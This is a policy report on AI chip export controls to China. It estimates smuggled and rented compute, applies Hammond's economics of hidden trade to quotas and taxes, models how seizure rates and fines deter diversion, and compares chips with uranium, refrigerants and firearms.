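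Lawful sales are easier to estimate than smuggling. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales to Chinese customers from the company's reported revenue, and ChinaTalk uses Epoch AI's data to put China's legal purchases of foreign chips at about 460,000 H100-equivalents. The top of ChinaTalk's range is about 1.4 times the bottom, while the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggling is more than five times the bottom.

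### Nvidia's contrary view

Nvidia has repeatedly said there is no indication of large-scale diversion of its chips to China, according to 3DTested's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. The known total is small if only court-proven quantities count. The $50 million of chips in the Hao Global case is a tiny fraction of Nvidia's sales. Even the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list are only about 1.4 per cent of the roughly 20 million that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide.

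To judge the controls, however, it is better to compare smuggled compute with China's own supply. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is larger than the estimate of all the compute China bought legally from foreign chipmakers. The lack of visible diversion is also weak evidence against large-scale diversion if, as prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case, smugglers have staged replica servers for inspectors to count. Sun's guilty plea makes it even harder to claim that there is no evidence of large-scale diversion, although it does not establish how many servers reached China.

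Nvidia has a commercial reason to play down diversion, because tighter controls could reduce its sales. CNAS was arguing for a larger enforcement budget when it published its estimate. These interests are not evidence of how many chips were diverted.

### Compute that Chinese firms rent abroad

Epoch AI's total excludes cloud rental. Prosecutors had little reason to look for rental while it was generally lawful, so researchers rely instead on press reports, tender documents and company accounts. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms can use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents through cloud rental, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. If that is right, Chinese companies obtained more compute by renting than by smuggling.

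ChinaTalk calls this figure "the mother of all uncertainties". Zakaria added up ranges for known projects, including a large ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia, and sites linked to Tencent and Alibaba elsewhere in South-East Asia. He then applied a multiplier for undiscovered rentals, which has the same weakness as the detection rate for smuggling. He asked the four main American cloud providers what share of their compute served Chinese companies, but none would tell him.

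King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates a lower and an upper bound on these rentals. The lower bound, about 670,000 H100-equivalents, comes from reports of actual rentals. For the upper bound, she starts with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that do not rent out compute leaves about 16 million, and removing the capacity set aside for American AI laboratories leaves about 11 million. She estimates that about 9 million are commercially available to rent, which is the upper bound because it assumes Chinese firms rent all of them. King thinks the true figure is probably close to 670,000, provided the reports are accurate.

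Only a few deals have a published chip count. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes how INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and how Tencent got access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese provider in a $1.2 billion deal. Together, these chips amount to roughly 43,000 H100-equivalents, or about 6 per cent of King's lower bound. Tan found much less information about Chinese firms renting compute inside the United States, which was also legal when he wrote in May.

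Distance from China is no reason to exclude rented compute from an estimate of what Chinese developers can train. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese firms can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data between countries, but a training run mainly needs fast connections between the chips in the cluster, and those chips can all be in one Malaysian building. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have already trained their latest language models on chips in South-East Asia.

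A later estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, put compute rented overseas at 23 per cent of China's total in 2026, possibly rising to 32 per cent in 2027. The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* reported these figures, citing the investment bank Natixis. ChinaTalk's numbers imply a larger share, about 36 per cent. The difference does not show that rentals fell, because the two figures may cover different dates and China's own stock of chips was growing. Natixis also reported that South-East Asia hosted about two-thirds of China's overseas rental demand.

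Adding smuggled and rented compute together can count some chips twice. For example, if Megaspeed's missing chips are at an uncounted site abroad and serve a Chinese customer, they belong only in the rental total.

### Johor's data centres

S&P Global estimated that Chinese technology companies lease about 65 per cent of data-centre capacity in Johor, according to The Korea Times. The industry measures capacity in megawatts of power, so this estimate does not show how many AI chips those companies use. Some of the space may hold ordinary servers. The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* notes that data centres in Malaysia also run social media and online shopping services.

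Natixis estimated that 32 per cent of live capacity across Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia had known Chinese owners or tenants. The share would be 63 per cent if every unidentified tenant were Chinese. The gap of 31 percentage points exists because operators do not have to publish their tenants' names.

To turn Johor's 65 per cent into a number of chips, one first needs to know the state's total capacity, on which published figures differ widely:

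- AMRO's *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), from a regional economic research office, gives 397 megawatts of existing supply.
- Moody's gives about 897 megawatts of installed capacity, according to Bernama's *Johor Emerges As Cost-efficient Data Centre Alternative To Singapore*.
- S&P's data-centre research arm gives 2,632 megawatts in operation, according to Caixin's *中资租户占比高 美国算力新规冲击柔佛算力枢纽* (2026).

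Suppose Chinese tenants used their entire 65 per cent share for H100s, and each chip needed 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. They could run about 170,000 H100s on the first figure, 390,000 on the second and 1.1 million on the third. The newer B200 does more computing per watt, so the same power could support more H100-equivalents. Differences in date and definition may explain some of the gap between the three sources, but a researcher who picks one without checking could be wrong by a factor of six.

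### What power and trade data could add

Electricity meter readings would give a better estimate than the capacity of the buildings. The Business Times' *Malaysia data centre boom enters ‘reset mode’ as resource, funding realities bite* reports that Malaysia's data centres drew 850 megawatts in 2025, 55 per cent of what the authorities had approved. Operators must now declare their expected demand each year and pay a penalty if they use less than 85 per cent of it during their first four years. The authorities could compare these declarations with meter readings and with the AI chips operators report having at each site.

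A large gap between a site's reported chip count and its power use would be easy to see. If a B200 and its share of the server and cooling need about 2 kilowatts, 50,000 of them need 100 megawatts when busy. If an operator claims to run that many at a site that draws only 20 megawatts, either the site has fewer chips or most of them are idle. However, power readings don't show who is renting the chips or whether the chips are permitted or restricted.

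Trade statistics could help estimate how many chips entered a country. Natixis lists Malaysia's server imports among the early signs of how the November 2026 rule is affecting the market. In principle, a government could take imports, subtract recorded re-exports and compare the remainder with the servers installed in the country. Investigators would then know where to look for missing hardware, even without a tip about a particular company.

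These totals would still be too imprecise to reveal most small diversions. If a country imports $20 billion of servers a year and its figures are wrong by 5 per cent, the $1 billion error could hide about 32,000 chips at the average price in the Supermicro case. Smugglers can also declare servers as something else. A power meter would not have exposed the replicas in the Supermicro case, because real servers waiting in a warehouse draw no power either.

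## What can any rule achieve when trades are hidden?

A government that cannot see resales needs rules that still work after resale. Economists have studied this problem since the late 1970s, mainly for taxes, rationing and insurance. In their models, a government wants to treat people according to their needs, but people can lie about their needs and then trade with one another in private. *Markets as Constraints* (Hammond 1987) shows that the allocations a government can achieve despite the lying and private trade are roughly those a market would produce, in which everyone faces the same price for each tradeable good and people whom the government cannot tell apart have the same options.

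Hammond's result is about tradeable goods in general, so applying it to AI chips is an inference. Chips also fit his model imperfectly, partly because a few buyers are big enough to move the price. But his logic helps explain why some compute rules stop working as soon as buyers can resell, while others keep working.

### When people can lie but not trade

Suppose a regulator sells chips on two sets of terms. A start-up may buy up to 100 chips at $20,000 each, and a large company may buy as many as it wants at $40,000 each. If the regulator cannot check which buyers are start-ups, every buyer can choose either offer. A company that needs 5,000 chips will still choose the $40,000 offer, because 100 chips are of little use to it. The regulator can therefore separate large buyers from start-ups without checking their claims.

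Hammond (2004), in *Competitive Market Mechanisms as Social Choice Procedures*, calls a scheme strategyproof if nobody can gain by claiming to be a different type of person. He shows that a scheme is strategyproof exactly when it amounts to offering the same menu to all the people the regulator cannot tell apart and letting them choose from it. The price per unit can vary along the menu, so a regulator could charge more per chip for large orders, or offer a small ration at a low price, without giving buyers a reason to lie.

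The menu may also depend on facts the regulator can observe. Hammond's example is date of birth, which lets a state pay pensions only to older people. A chip regulator can observe where a company is registered, but the smuggling cases show that this is a poor predictor of where its chips will go.

### Adding private trades

To show what private trade changes, Hammond imagines scholars, who mostly want books, and prodigals, who mostly want luxuries. Suppose, with numbers invented for this report, that a book and a luxury each cost 1. The government gives each scholar 8 books and 2 luxuries, worth 10 in total, and each prodigal 5 books and 9 luxuries, worth 14. A scholar who claimed to be a prodigal would get a more valuable package but lose 3 books. If scholars care enough about books, none will lie, even though the scheme favours prodigals.

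If people can trade, a scholar can claim to be a prodigal, collect 5 books and 9 luxuries, and swap 5 of the luxuries for 4 books. The scholar ends up with 9 books and 4 luxuries, more of both than an honest scholar gets. The prodigals who make the swap gain too, because they value a book and a luxury about equally and receive 5 luxuries for 4 books. None of them has to give up many books, since the scholar can trade a little with each of several people. Every scholar now has a reason to lie, and the government doesn't have enough goods to give everyone the prodigals' package.

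The cheap offer to start-ups fails in the same way, with money as the second good. A start-up buys 100 chips at $20,000 each and sells them to the large company at $30,000 each, so each side gains $10,000 per chip. The large company can get all 5,000 of its chips this way from 50 start-ups, which it can set up itself.

### Hammond's theorem

Hammond (1998), in *Multilaterally Strategy-Proof Mechanisms in Random Aumann–Hildenbrand Macroeconomies*, gives a precise definition of this kind of manipulation. In slightly simplified notation, let f_i(θ) be the package that person i receives after claiming to be type θ. A package lists a quantity of every good, including money. A finite group can manipulate the scheme if its members can find false claims s_i and private trades t_i such that:

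- the private trades add up to zero, so that whatever one member gives away another receives; and
- every member prefers f_i(s_i) + t_i to f_i(θ_i), the package that the honest claim θ_i would bring.

A scheme is multilaterally strategyproof if no group that could form can gain by lying and trading among its members. A person acting alone has nobody to trade with, so in that case the definition only requires that they can't gain by lying.

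Hammond also requires the false claim to be feasible. He assumes that people who cannot carry out the official trade that goes with their claim will be caught in time. A company that claims to need 10,000 servers for its data centre must therefore have a data centre or fake one, using the kind of false leases and replica servers that prosecutors describe in the Supermicro case.

To prove that uniform prices prevent manipulation, suppose everyone faces the same price for each good, and person i can spend an amount m_i that does not depend on what i claims. Honest people get the best package they can afford, so anything they like better must cost more than m_i. If a group manipulates the scheme and every member ends up with something better, then f_i(s_i) + t_i costs more than m_i for each member. The official package f_i(s_i) costs at most m_i, because the scheme offers only packages within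 i's budget, so each member's private trades t_i must have a positive net market value. This is impossible because the group's trades add up to zero, so their total value is also zero.

Under further assumptions, uniform prices are also the only way to prevent manipulation. Suppose one company would pay $50,000 for another chip, and a second would sell one for $30,000. Both gain if they trade at $40,000, so the original allocation does not last. In an allocation that does last, an extra chip is worth the same to everyone who might buy or sell one, and that common value acts as the price. Hammond assumes that people always want a little more of some tradeable good, and adds technical conditions that exclude cases such as large numbers of people who can barely afford the minimum they need.

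Governments can still favour people they can identify, because m_i may differ between them. They can give a university more money to spend on chips, but they cannot lower the price it effectively pays for one more chip. Suppose a university may buy 100 chips at $20,000 each when everyone else pays $40,000. This is equivalent to a gift of $2 million, because the university could resell the chips for that profit. It gives up $40,000 for each chip it keeps, so it will keep only those worth more than that to it.

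### Quotas, special prices and uniform taxes

A cap on how many chips each buyer may purchase is a typical rule that fails when trades are hidden. Suppose four companies may each buy 1,000 chips. One would pay $50,000 for every extra chip, and the others would sell theirs for $30,000. If they can trade in secret, the company willing to pay more can end up with all 4,000. The caps then affect who profits from the resale but not who uses the chips.

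Surcharges on large orders fail for the same reason. To discourage very large clusters, a regulator might charge $30,000 each for the first 1,000 chips and $60,000 for every chip after that. A company that wants 10,000 chips can have ten other buyers each purchase 1,000 and resell them to it. The company then pays about $30,000 per chip, plus whatever the ten buyers charge for their help.

A lottery doesn't help. If a regulator sells chips below the market price and draws the buyers at random, the winners can resell to whoever values the chips most. The lottery also attracts people with no use for a chip, because they can resell it at a profit.

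A limit on total supply still works when trades are hidden, because private trades can move chips between owners but cannot create any. If makers sell only a million chips, buyers can hold only a million between them, however often they resell. A uniform tax at the first sale also works, because every chip carries the same tax and no group can buy chips more cheaply on behalf of others. Exempting universities would undermine the tax, since other buyers would soon get their chips through a university.

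Both rules require the regulator to see every first sale, but not to know who holds a chip. The first sale is usually the best-recorded transaction in a chip's life. A second chipmaker outside the regulator's reach would weaken both rules, because it could sell untaxed chips or add to the supply.

Uniform taxes can do some good even though they are not tailored to each buyer. In *Markets and contracts*, Bisin, Geanakoplos and colleagues (2011) study large anonymous markets in which nobody can observe what any individual trades. The government in their model can only make the same lump-sum payment to everyone and tax trades at a constant rate. They prove that in almost all such economies, some combination of the two helps some people and harms nobody. But this improvement is economic and does not involve keeping a good away from anyone.

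Hidden trade limits other policies in similar ways. *Competitive Nonlinear Pricing under Adverse Selection* (Attar, Mariotti and Salanié, 2022) reviews research, from Hammond to recent models of taxation and banking, in which people trade outside a planner's control. In models of income tax with hidden financial markets, for example, the government cannot choose each person's savings, but it can still improve on the market by encouraging or discouraging saving in general. Whether it should encourage or discourage saving depends on how people's skills change over their lives.

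### Sellers who would like to discriminate

Chipmakers that want to favour some buyers face the same limits as governments. Suppose Nvidia has one large block of servers to sell, worth $100 million to one company and $60 million to another. If neither company can resell the servers, Nvidia can demand $95 million from the first and credibly threaten to sell to the second if it refuses.

Resale weakens that threat. If the rival bought the servers, the keener company could buy them from the rival, perhaps for $80 million if they split the difference, so it has little reason to pay Nvidia much more than that. The servers are worth only $60 million to the rival, but it would also pay Nvidia up to $80 million because it expects to resell them at that price. The keener company gets the servers whichever buyer Nvidia chooses, though the choice affects who makes the profit.

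Resale to the keener company is harmless if that company is a permitted user and Nvidia only wanted to charge it more. If an export control forbids sales to that company, the control fails whenever the permitted rival is willing to resell.

### Making goods harder to resell

Hammond's theorem applies only to goods that people can trade privately. Hammond (2000), in *Reassessing the Diamond/Mirrlees Efficiency Theorem*, points out that prices can still vary with the quantity a person buys if the good cannot be "freely and anonymously exchanged". Such goods can also be rationed, and he notes that both methods may leave people better off than uniform prices would. Attar and colleagues give insurance as an example. A policy names its beneficiary, so an insurer can track how much a customer has bought from it and charge more for additional cover, though it cannot see what the customer has bought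 from other insurers.

A chip that worked only for a named user would be worthless to anyone else, much like an insurance policy. The regulator could then set a different price or limit for each user. The theorem therefore supports making chips harder to resell as much as it supports uniform rules.

*A Market Based Solution to Price Externalities* (Kilenthong and Townsend, 2014) proposes a way to recover what resale destroys without changing the good itself. One of its examples is insurance that leaves customers with part of any loss so that they have a reason to take care. If customers can trade that remaining risk away, they lose that reason. The proposal would divide traders into separate exchanges. Each trader would pay a fee, or receive compensation, for the right to trade in one exchange, and could not trade with members of another. Markets would set the fees, so the government would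 not have to work out the right tax.

The proposal depends on registering and identifying traders and keeping them inside their own exchange. Kilenthong and Townsend think that financial markets already have the technology for this. A chip market would need a register of owners and a way to stop registered owners from quietly selling to unregistered ones. A regulator who can't observe trades doesn't know who owns the chips or who is selling them to whom, so the proposal is more useful for measuring what that information is worth than for regulating without it.

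### When hidden trade costs money

Hammond's groups trade freely and without risk, but smugglers have to pay for shipping and false paperwork, and they sometimes lose the goods. Because of these costs, a regulator can keep some difference between what permitted and restricted buyers pay.

Suppose a permitted buyer can get a chip for p and resell it to a restricted buyer for r. Moving it secretly costs k. With probability q the authorities seize the chip on the way, in which case the smuggler receives nothing for it and pays a fine F. The expected profit is:

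(1 − q)r − qF − p − k

This is positive, and diversion pays, when:

r − p − k > q(r + F)

The left side is the profit on a chip that gets through. The right side is the expected cost of seizure, which includes the lost sale and the fine. Diversion is no longer profitable once the probability of seizure reaches (r − p − k) / (r + F).

If, for illustration, p is $30,000, r is $50,000 and k is $3,000, the profit on a successful delivery is $17,000. Without a fine, the authorities would have to seize 34 per cent of diverted chips to make smuggling unprofitable. With a fine of $100,000 per chip, they would have to seize only about 11 per cent.

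| Fine per chip | Seizure rate needed if r = $50,000 | Seizure rate needed if r = $80,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 59% |
| $50,000 | 17% | 36% |
| $100,000 | 11% | 26% |
| $300,000 | 5% | 12% |
| $1,000,000 | 1.6% | 4.4% |

At a resale price of $80,000, the profit on a successful delivery rises from $17,000 to $47,000, and with a $100,000 fine the authorities need to seize more than twice the share of chips. Raising the smuggler's other costs, k, from $3,000 to $10,000 would reduce the required seizure rate at the lower resale price from 34 to 20 per cent without a fine, and from 11 to 7 per cent with the $100,000 fine.

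The seizure rate in the formula is lower than Epoch AI's detection rate, which also counts diversions discovered after delivery. A smuggler caught after delivery has already received r. If d is the probability of being caught later, and the only penalty is a fine, diversion pays when r − p − k exceeds dF. With the same illustrative values and a $100,000 fine, the authorities would have to catch 17 per cent of diversions instead of 11 per cent. Without a fine, no detection rate would be high enough. If a court also takes the proceeds of the sale, the smuggler loses r, as in a seizure, and the required rate returns to 11 per cent.

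A large fine deters only someone who expects to pay it. A front company like Hao Global can go bankrupt with most of a fine unpaid, so the relevant F is closer to what the company or its owner has to lose, including the owner's liberty. The formula also treats each chip as a separate gamble. A smuggler who makes ten shipments, each with an 11 per cent chance of seizure, has only about a 31 per cent chance of getting them all through. If the first seizure leads investigators to the earlier shipments, the expected penalty per chip is higher than the formula gives.

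### Partial deterrence

Smuggling does not have to stop for enforcement to be useful. If smugglers compete with one another, the resale price should settle at the level where they just break even:

r = (p + k + qF) / (1 − q)

With no seizures, the restricted buyer pays $33,000, which is the permitted price plus the smuggler's costs. A 5 per cent seizure rate and a $100,000 fine raise this to $40,000. The regulator can then keep the restricted price up to $10,000 above the permitted price. If the gap grows wider, more smugglers enter and sell until it falls back to $10,000. Hammond's result is the special case in which the smuggler's costs and the seizure rate are both zero, so the two prices must be equal.

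A higher price means the restricted buyer gets less compute for its money. With $1 billion, it could buy about 30,300 chips at $33,000 each. At a 10 per cent seizure rate, the price would rise to about $47,800 and the same budget would buy about 20,900 chips. At 20 per cent, it would buy about 15,100, or about half the original number. Someone who judged the control only by whether chips still reached the restricted country would miss this reduction and call the control a failure in every case.

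These calculations assume that smugglers can obtain as many chips as they want at price p. If permitted sellers ration their stock, competition for it may push up the price before any smuggling begins. A government that badly wants chips may also pay well above the break-even price, which raises smugglers' profits and the seizure rate needed to deter them.

The possibility of resale affects who buys chips. A buyer who intends to divert a chip can pay up to (1 − q)r − qF − k for it. With a resale price r of $50,000, a seizure rate q of 5 per cent, k = $3,000 and no fine F, that is $44,500. An honest company that values the chip at $40,000 would lose to this buyer in an auction. With a $100,000 fine, the diverter could pay only $39,500, and the honest company would win. If penalties are weak, selling to the highest bidder among permitted buyers can therefore favour those who can smuggle chips.

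### A uniform price and a dangerous buyer

The main difficulty for security rules is that the harm from a chip depends on who uses it. The same number of chips may be harmless in one company's data centre and dangerous in another's. A tonne of carbon dioxide, by contrast, does the same damage whoever emits it, so a tax can charge emitters for the damage knowing only how much each one emits.

A close parallel in economics is a market where the buyer's hidden type affects the seller's costs. Attar and colleagues find that hidden trade is especially damaging in such markets. Suppose half of an insurer's customers cost it 10 per unit of cover and the other half cost it 30. The insurer cannot tell them apart, and customers can secretly buy from other insurers too. Only one price schedule covers its costs and leaves rivals no profitable offer to make. Everyone pays the average cost of 20 per unit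 for the amount of cover that low-cost customers want, and high-cost customers pay 30 per unit for anything more. A government that must also leave rivals no profitable offer has to use the same schedule, even though it could do better if it could see the trades.

The comparison between insurance and chips is loose, because an insurer bears the cost of a risky customer, while the harm from a dangerous chip user falls on other people. A chipmaker has no financial reason to charge for that harm, but a government could add a tax. If trades were hidden, the government would have to charge all buyers the same tax.

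A tax set at the average harm per chip can work badly, as an invented example shows. Suppose lawful buyers want a million chips at the current price of $30,000 each. Their demand falls linearly as the price rises and reaches zero at $60,000. One dangerous buyer wants 10,000 chips, will pay up to $50,000 for each, and would do $500,000 of harm with each one. The harm averages about $5,000 per chip across all buyers. A tax of that amount would cut lawful purchases by about 167,000 chips, and the dangerous buyer would still buy all 10,000.

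To price out the dangerous buyer, the tax would have to be just over $20,000. Lawful purchases would then fall by two-thirds, to about 333,000 chips. The lost purchases would have given lawful users about $6.7 billion in benefit beyond what the chips cost them, which is more than the $5 billion of harm prevented. A limit on total supply that raised the price to the same level would exclude the same buyers, but chipmakers rather than the government would collect the extra money. If the dangerous buyer were willing to pay more than $60,000, no uniform price could exclude it without excluding everyone else.

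A uniform tax or supply limit makes more sense when the danger comes from the total amount of compute, whoever holds it. A government trying to slow all AI developers, for example, would not need to know which of them had bought a particular chip. Most export controls aim more narrowly to deny chips to certain users while leaving others free to buy them.

Enforcement against diversion can raise the price for dangerous buyers alone. With the values used earlier, a seizure rate of just over 11 per cent and a fine of $100,000 would push the smuggler's break-even price above $50,000, so the dangerous buyer would drop out while lawful buyers could still get chips for $30,000. But customs officers would need to identify the shipments going to that buyer, and a smuggler with a good front company would try to make them look lawful.

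## Where does computing hardware differ from other goods that are traded secretly?

Hammond's theorem fits best where many small, anonymous traders can exchange interchangeable goods cheaply, and where the person who ends up with a good uses it. AI chips depart from each condition to some degree. Most of these differences make chips easier to control than guns or refrigerant gas, but rental makes them harder to control because a company can use a chip on another continent without possessing it.

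### Few makers, many resellers

The chip trade is anonymous only in the later stages of the supply chain. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how few companies control the earlier stages. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines for the finest circuits. A regulator would have to monitor a few dozen sites at most to count new chips.

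The largest buyers are also conspicuous. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Epoch AI attributes another 1.12 million to China in general, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to small known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, and this number is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

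That limit depends on accurate ownership records. Servers that went to China through the Supermicro scheme could still be listed as the property of the South-East Asian firm that ordered them. Production may also not stay concentrated among a few makers. Ansari cites one assessment that Chinese chipmaking is generations behind in lithography and another that China's own chips are close to matching recent Western designs.

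### Serial numbers and support

Carbon permits and refrigerant gas are interchangeable, so nobody can tell which kilogram of gas came from which factory. AI chips, by contrast, can be identified individually. Investigators have already used serial numbers to follow servers from Singapore to Shanghai, although a forger can move a serial number sticker with a hair dryer. Attestation is harder to fake because the chip signs a message with a secret key it has held since manufacture, and a forger would have to extract that key to imitate the signature.

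A chip's identity helps only if someone queries the chip for it and the holder lets the response through. Ansari adds that the H100's security features were meant for cloud customers sharing a machine and don't protect the chip from someone who can physically take it apart. A well-equipped state laboratory could probably defeat them on single chips, but defeating them on thousands would be impractically expensive. Physical attacks are therefore a greater threat to the secrets stored in a small hoard of chips than to a large register of chips.

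A buyer of smuggled chips also loses the maker's support, but the loss is limited. Anyone can download Nvidia's drivers. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) estimates that defects missed by factory testing lead vendors to replace about 0.5 per cent of compute chips over their lifetime. Someone with 10,000 smuggled chips and no warranty would therefore lose about 50 to such defects. Chips also fail for other reasons, but Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small firms in Shenzhen were repairing restricted Nvidia chips.

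Makers could increase this dependence by building chips that stop working unless the provider regularly renews their authorisation, as *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests. Without this requirement, a diverted H100 works as well for its new owner as it did for the old one.

### Cheap to move and lawful to resell

An eight-H100 server cost about $280,000 in the Earthmade case, and Nvidia's own version weighs about 130 kilograms, which works out to more than $2,000 per kilogram. Even at $10 a kilogram, flying the server to Asia would cost $1,300, or less than half a per cent of its price. If refrigerant sold for $20 a kilogram, a smuggler would have to move 14 tonnes to match the server's value.

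Shipping chips costs almost nothing, which is close to the theory's assumption that trade is costless. False paperwork and the risk of seizure cost more than freight, but most of that risk ends at the Chinese border because reselling the chips inside China is legal. By contrast, someone holding smuggled enriched uranium risks prosecution almost everywhere.

Authorities are much more likely to seize a chip if every transfer is illegal than if only the first one is. Suppose a chip is transferred four times and each illegal transfer carries a 5 per cent risk of seizure. If all four transfers are illegal, the authorities have about a 19 per cent chance of seizing the chip. If only the first is illegal, the chance is 5 per cent.

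### Using a chip without holding it

A person must physically have a gun to use it, but a cloud customer can use a chip without ever touching it. Checks on the hardware therefore cannot tell one tenant from another. The same set of chips can serve a Malaysian bank and a Chinese AI developer on the same day, so even a perfect register of chip owners would not list the users.

One advantage of rental for a regulator is that a permitted company keeps the chip and can cut a user off, which a seller cannot do after a resale. This makes hidden rentals easier to stop than hidden resales once somebody discovers them, although they are also easier to start.

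### What power use reveals

Large numbers of chips use a lot of electricity and release all that energy as heat. Koopmanschap and Barten assume about one kilowatt for each H100, including its share of the server's power. If the figure were 1.5 kilowatts, every load below would be 50% higher.

| H100s | Continuous load | What an outsider could see | Data centres of at least this size |
|---|---|---|---|
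| 100 | 100 kilowatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers beside a fairly small building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | A very large site with a major grid connection or its own power plant | About 140 |

The counts are worldwide estimates from 2023 by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim. The middle count is probably too low because it misses many company-owned and Chinese sites.

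An observer can learn almost nothing from a load of 100 kilowatts, because millions of American businesses draw similar amounts and 43 per cent of US commercial buildings have the same type of air-conditioning unit. Yet developers can do substantial work with this much power. Ansari reports that training BLOOM, a large open language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts.

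Ten thousand chips are much easier to spot. They fit into about 2,000 square metres but need cooling equipment normally found on far bigger buildings. Only 3 per cent of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. Joshua Clymer's program for finding data centres in satellite images detected every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below that. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their 10,000-chip threshold rests on this one analysis.

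A 100-megawatt site is hard to hide from anyone looking for it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) compares the power use of a few hundred thousand chips to that of a small city. But a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine can draw as much power, so power use alone doesn't identify a site as an AI data centre or show what its chips are doing. According to Ansari, nobody has published a false-alarm rate for detecting AI training from power use.

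Smugglers can also avoid building a large site. At about $31,000 a chip, the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case contained roughly 80,000 chips, which together would draw at least 80 megawatts. Spread over 80 sites, they would draw about one megawatt per site and need the kind of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets. A buyer could also put them in existing data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives this as a reason to track chips instead of searching for buildings, noting that some 500 data centres already exceed 10 megawatts.

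Better chips make the search harder each year. A 10-megawatt site can run about 6,700 H100s at 1.5 kilowatts each. The same site can run 5,000 B200s at 2 kilowatts each, and those do the work of 12,500 H100s.

Other evidence can fill some of the gaps. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests asking suppliers of specialised data-centre equipment where their products went, and combining satellite images with inspections of suspect sites. According to the paper, these methods would probably work less well for data centres that are underwater or otherwise well hidden.

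### How quickly a hidden stock loses value

AI chips lose most of their competitive value within a few years, partly because some fail but mainly because newer ones are better. Weapons and nuclear material can stay useful much longer. Rifles from the Second World War still fire, and uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years.

*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) gives a formula for this loss. It was written for data centres in space but works equally well for a hoard on the ground. Let λ be the yearly rate at which chips fail and g the yearly rate at which the newest chips improve in performance per watt. After t years, the hoard does e^(−(λ+g)t) of the work that the newest chips could do with the hoard's original power supply. Over T years, each unit of power delivers:

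(1 − e^(−(λ+g)T)) / (λ + g)

Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 5 per cent and g is 35 per cent, so that performance per watt doubles about every two years. After four years, 82 per cent of the chips still work, but the hoard does only 20 per cent of what new chips could do. Over the four years, it delivers about half as much computation as a stock that never failed and always matched the newest chips.

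By the same reasoning, if smugglers add 100,000 of the newest chips every year and each generation uses the same power per chip, the hidden stock settles at 100,000 / (λ + g), counted as the equivalent number of newest chips.

| Yearly improvement (g) | Value of a hoard after four years | Level at which the stock settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82% | 2 million |
| 10% | 55% | 670,000 |
| 20% | 37% | 400,000 |
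| 35% | 20% | 250,000 |
| 50% | 11% | 180,000 |

Interrupting the supply of chips is far more effective because they become obsolete quickly. If the authorities stopped all smuggling for a year, the stock of 250,000 would lose a third of its value, compared with only 5 per cent for a stock that never became obsolete. Chip controls therefore depend mostly on the last few years of sales, whereas gun control has to deal with weapons sold decades ago.

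*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) notes, however, that owners can extend the economic life of old chips by moving them to less demanding work. A chip also does not get slower when a better one appears. Ten thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed need about 29 days to perform 10^25 FLOP, and those that still work in 2030 will be just as fast.

Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability requires. Chip obsolescence therefore helps a government keep a rival behind the leading developers much more than it helps a government stop anyone from ever reaching a particular dangerous capability.

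Makers can also improve security when chips are replaced, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect better protections to spread this way. They would require owners to prove that they had scrapped obsolete chips, since owners could otherwise report chips as scrapped and secretly sell them. To deal with the large stock of recent chips that would lack the new security features, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a census based on makers' records, followed by a recall of some chips to add the features. Owners who wanted to stay hidden would be unlikely to return their chips.

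### Uranium, refrigerants and firearms

| | AI chips | Enriched uranium | Ozone-depleting refrigerants | Firearms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of makers | One to three at many steps | A small number of enrichment companies and states | Many, including small illegal plants | Thousands, plus home-made guns |
| Unit identity | Serial number and, on recent chips, a secret key | None on the material, but its isotopes can hint at its origin | None on the gas | Serial number, which criminals can grind off |
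| Visibility in use | Power and heat, if clustered | Radiation, which lead can block | Leaks that air samples can detect | Mostly after a crime |
| Decay | A few years at the frontier | Negligible | Slow in a sealed cylinder | Decades |
| Need for the maker's support | Some | None | None | Very little |
| Can use be sold without moving the object? | Yes, through cloud rental | Electricity can; a weapon cannot | Cooling can | Only by hiring the person who holds the gun |

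Uranium's radiation is less help in catching smugglers than the table may suggest. In 2010 two Armenians pleaded guilty in Georgia to smuggling 18 grams of highly enriched uranium into the country by train, in a lead-lined packet. They were caught because their buyer was an undercover officer. Border detectors help against careless smugglers, but a human source mattered more in this case, and one could also expose a chip deal.

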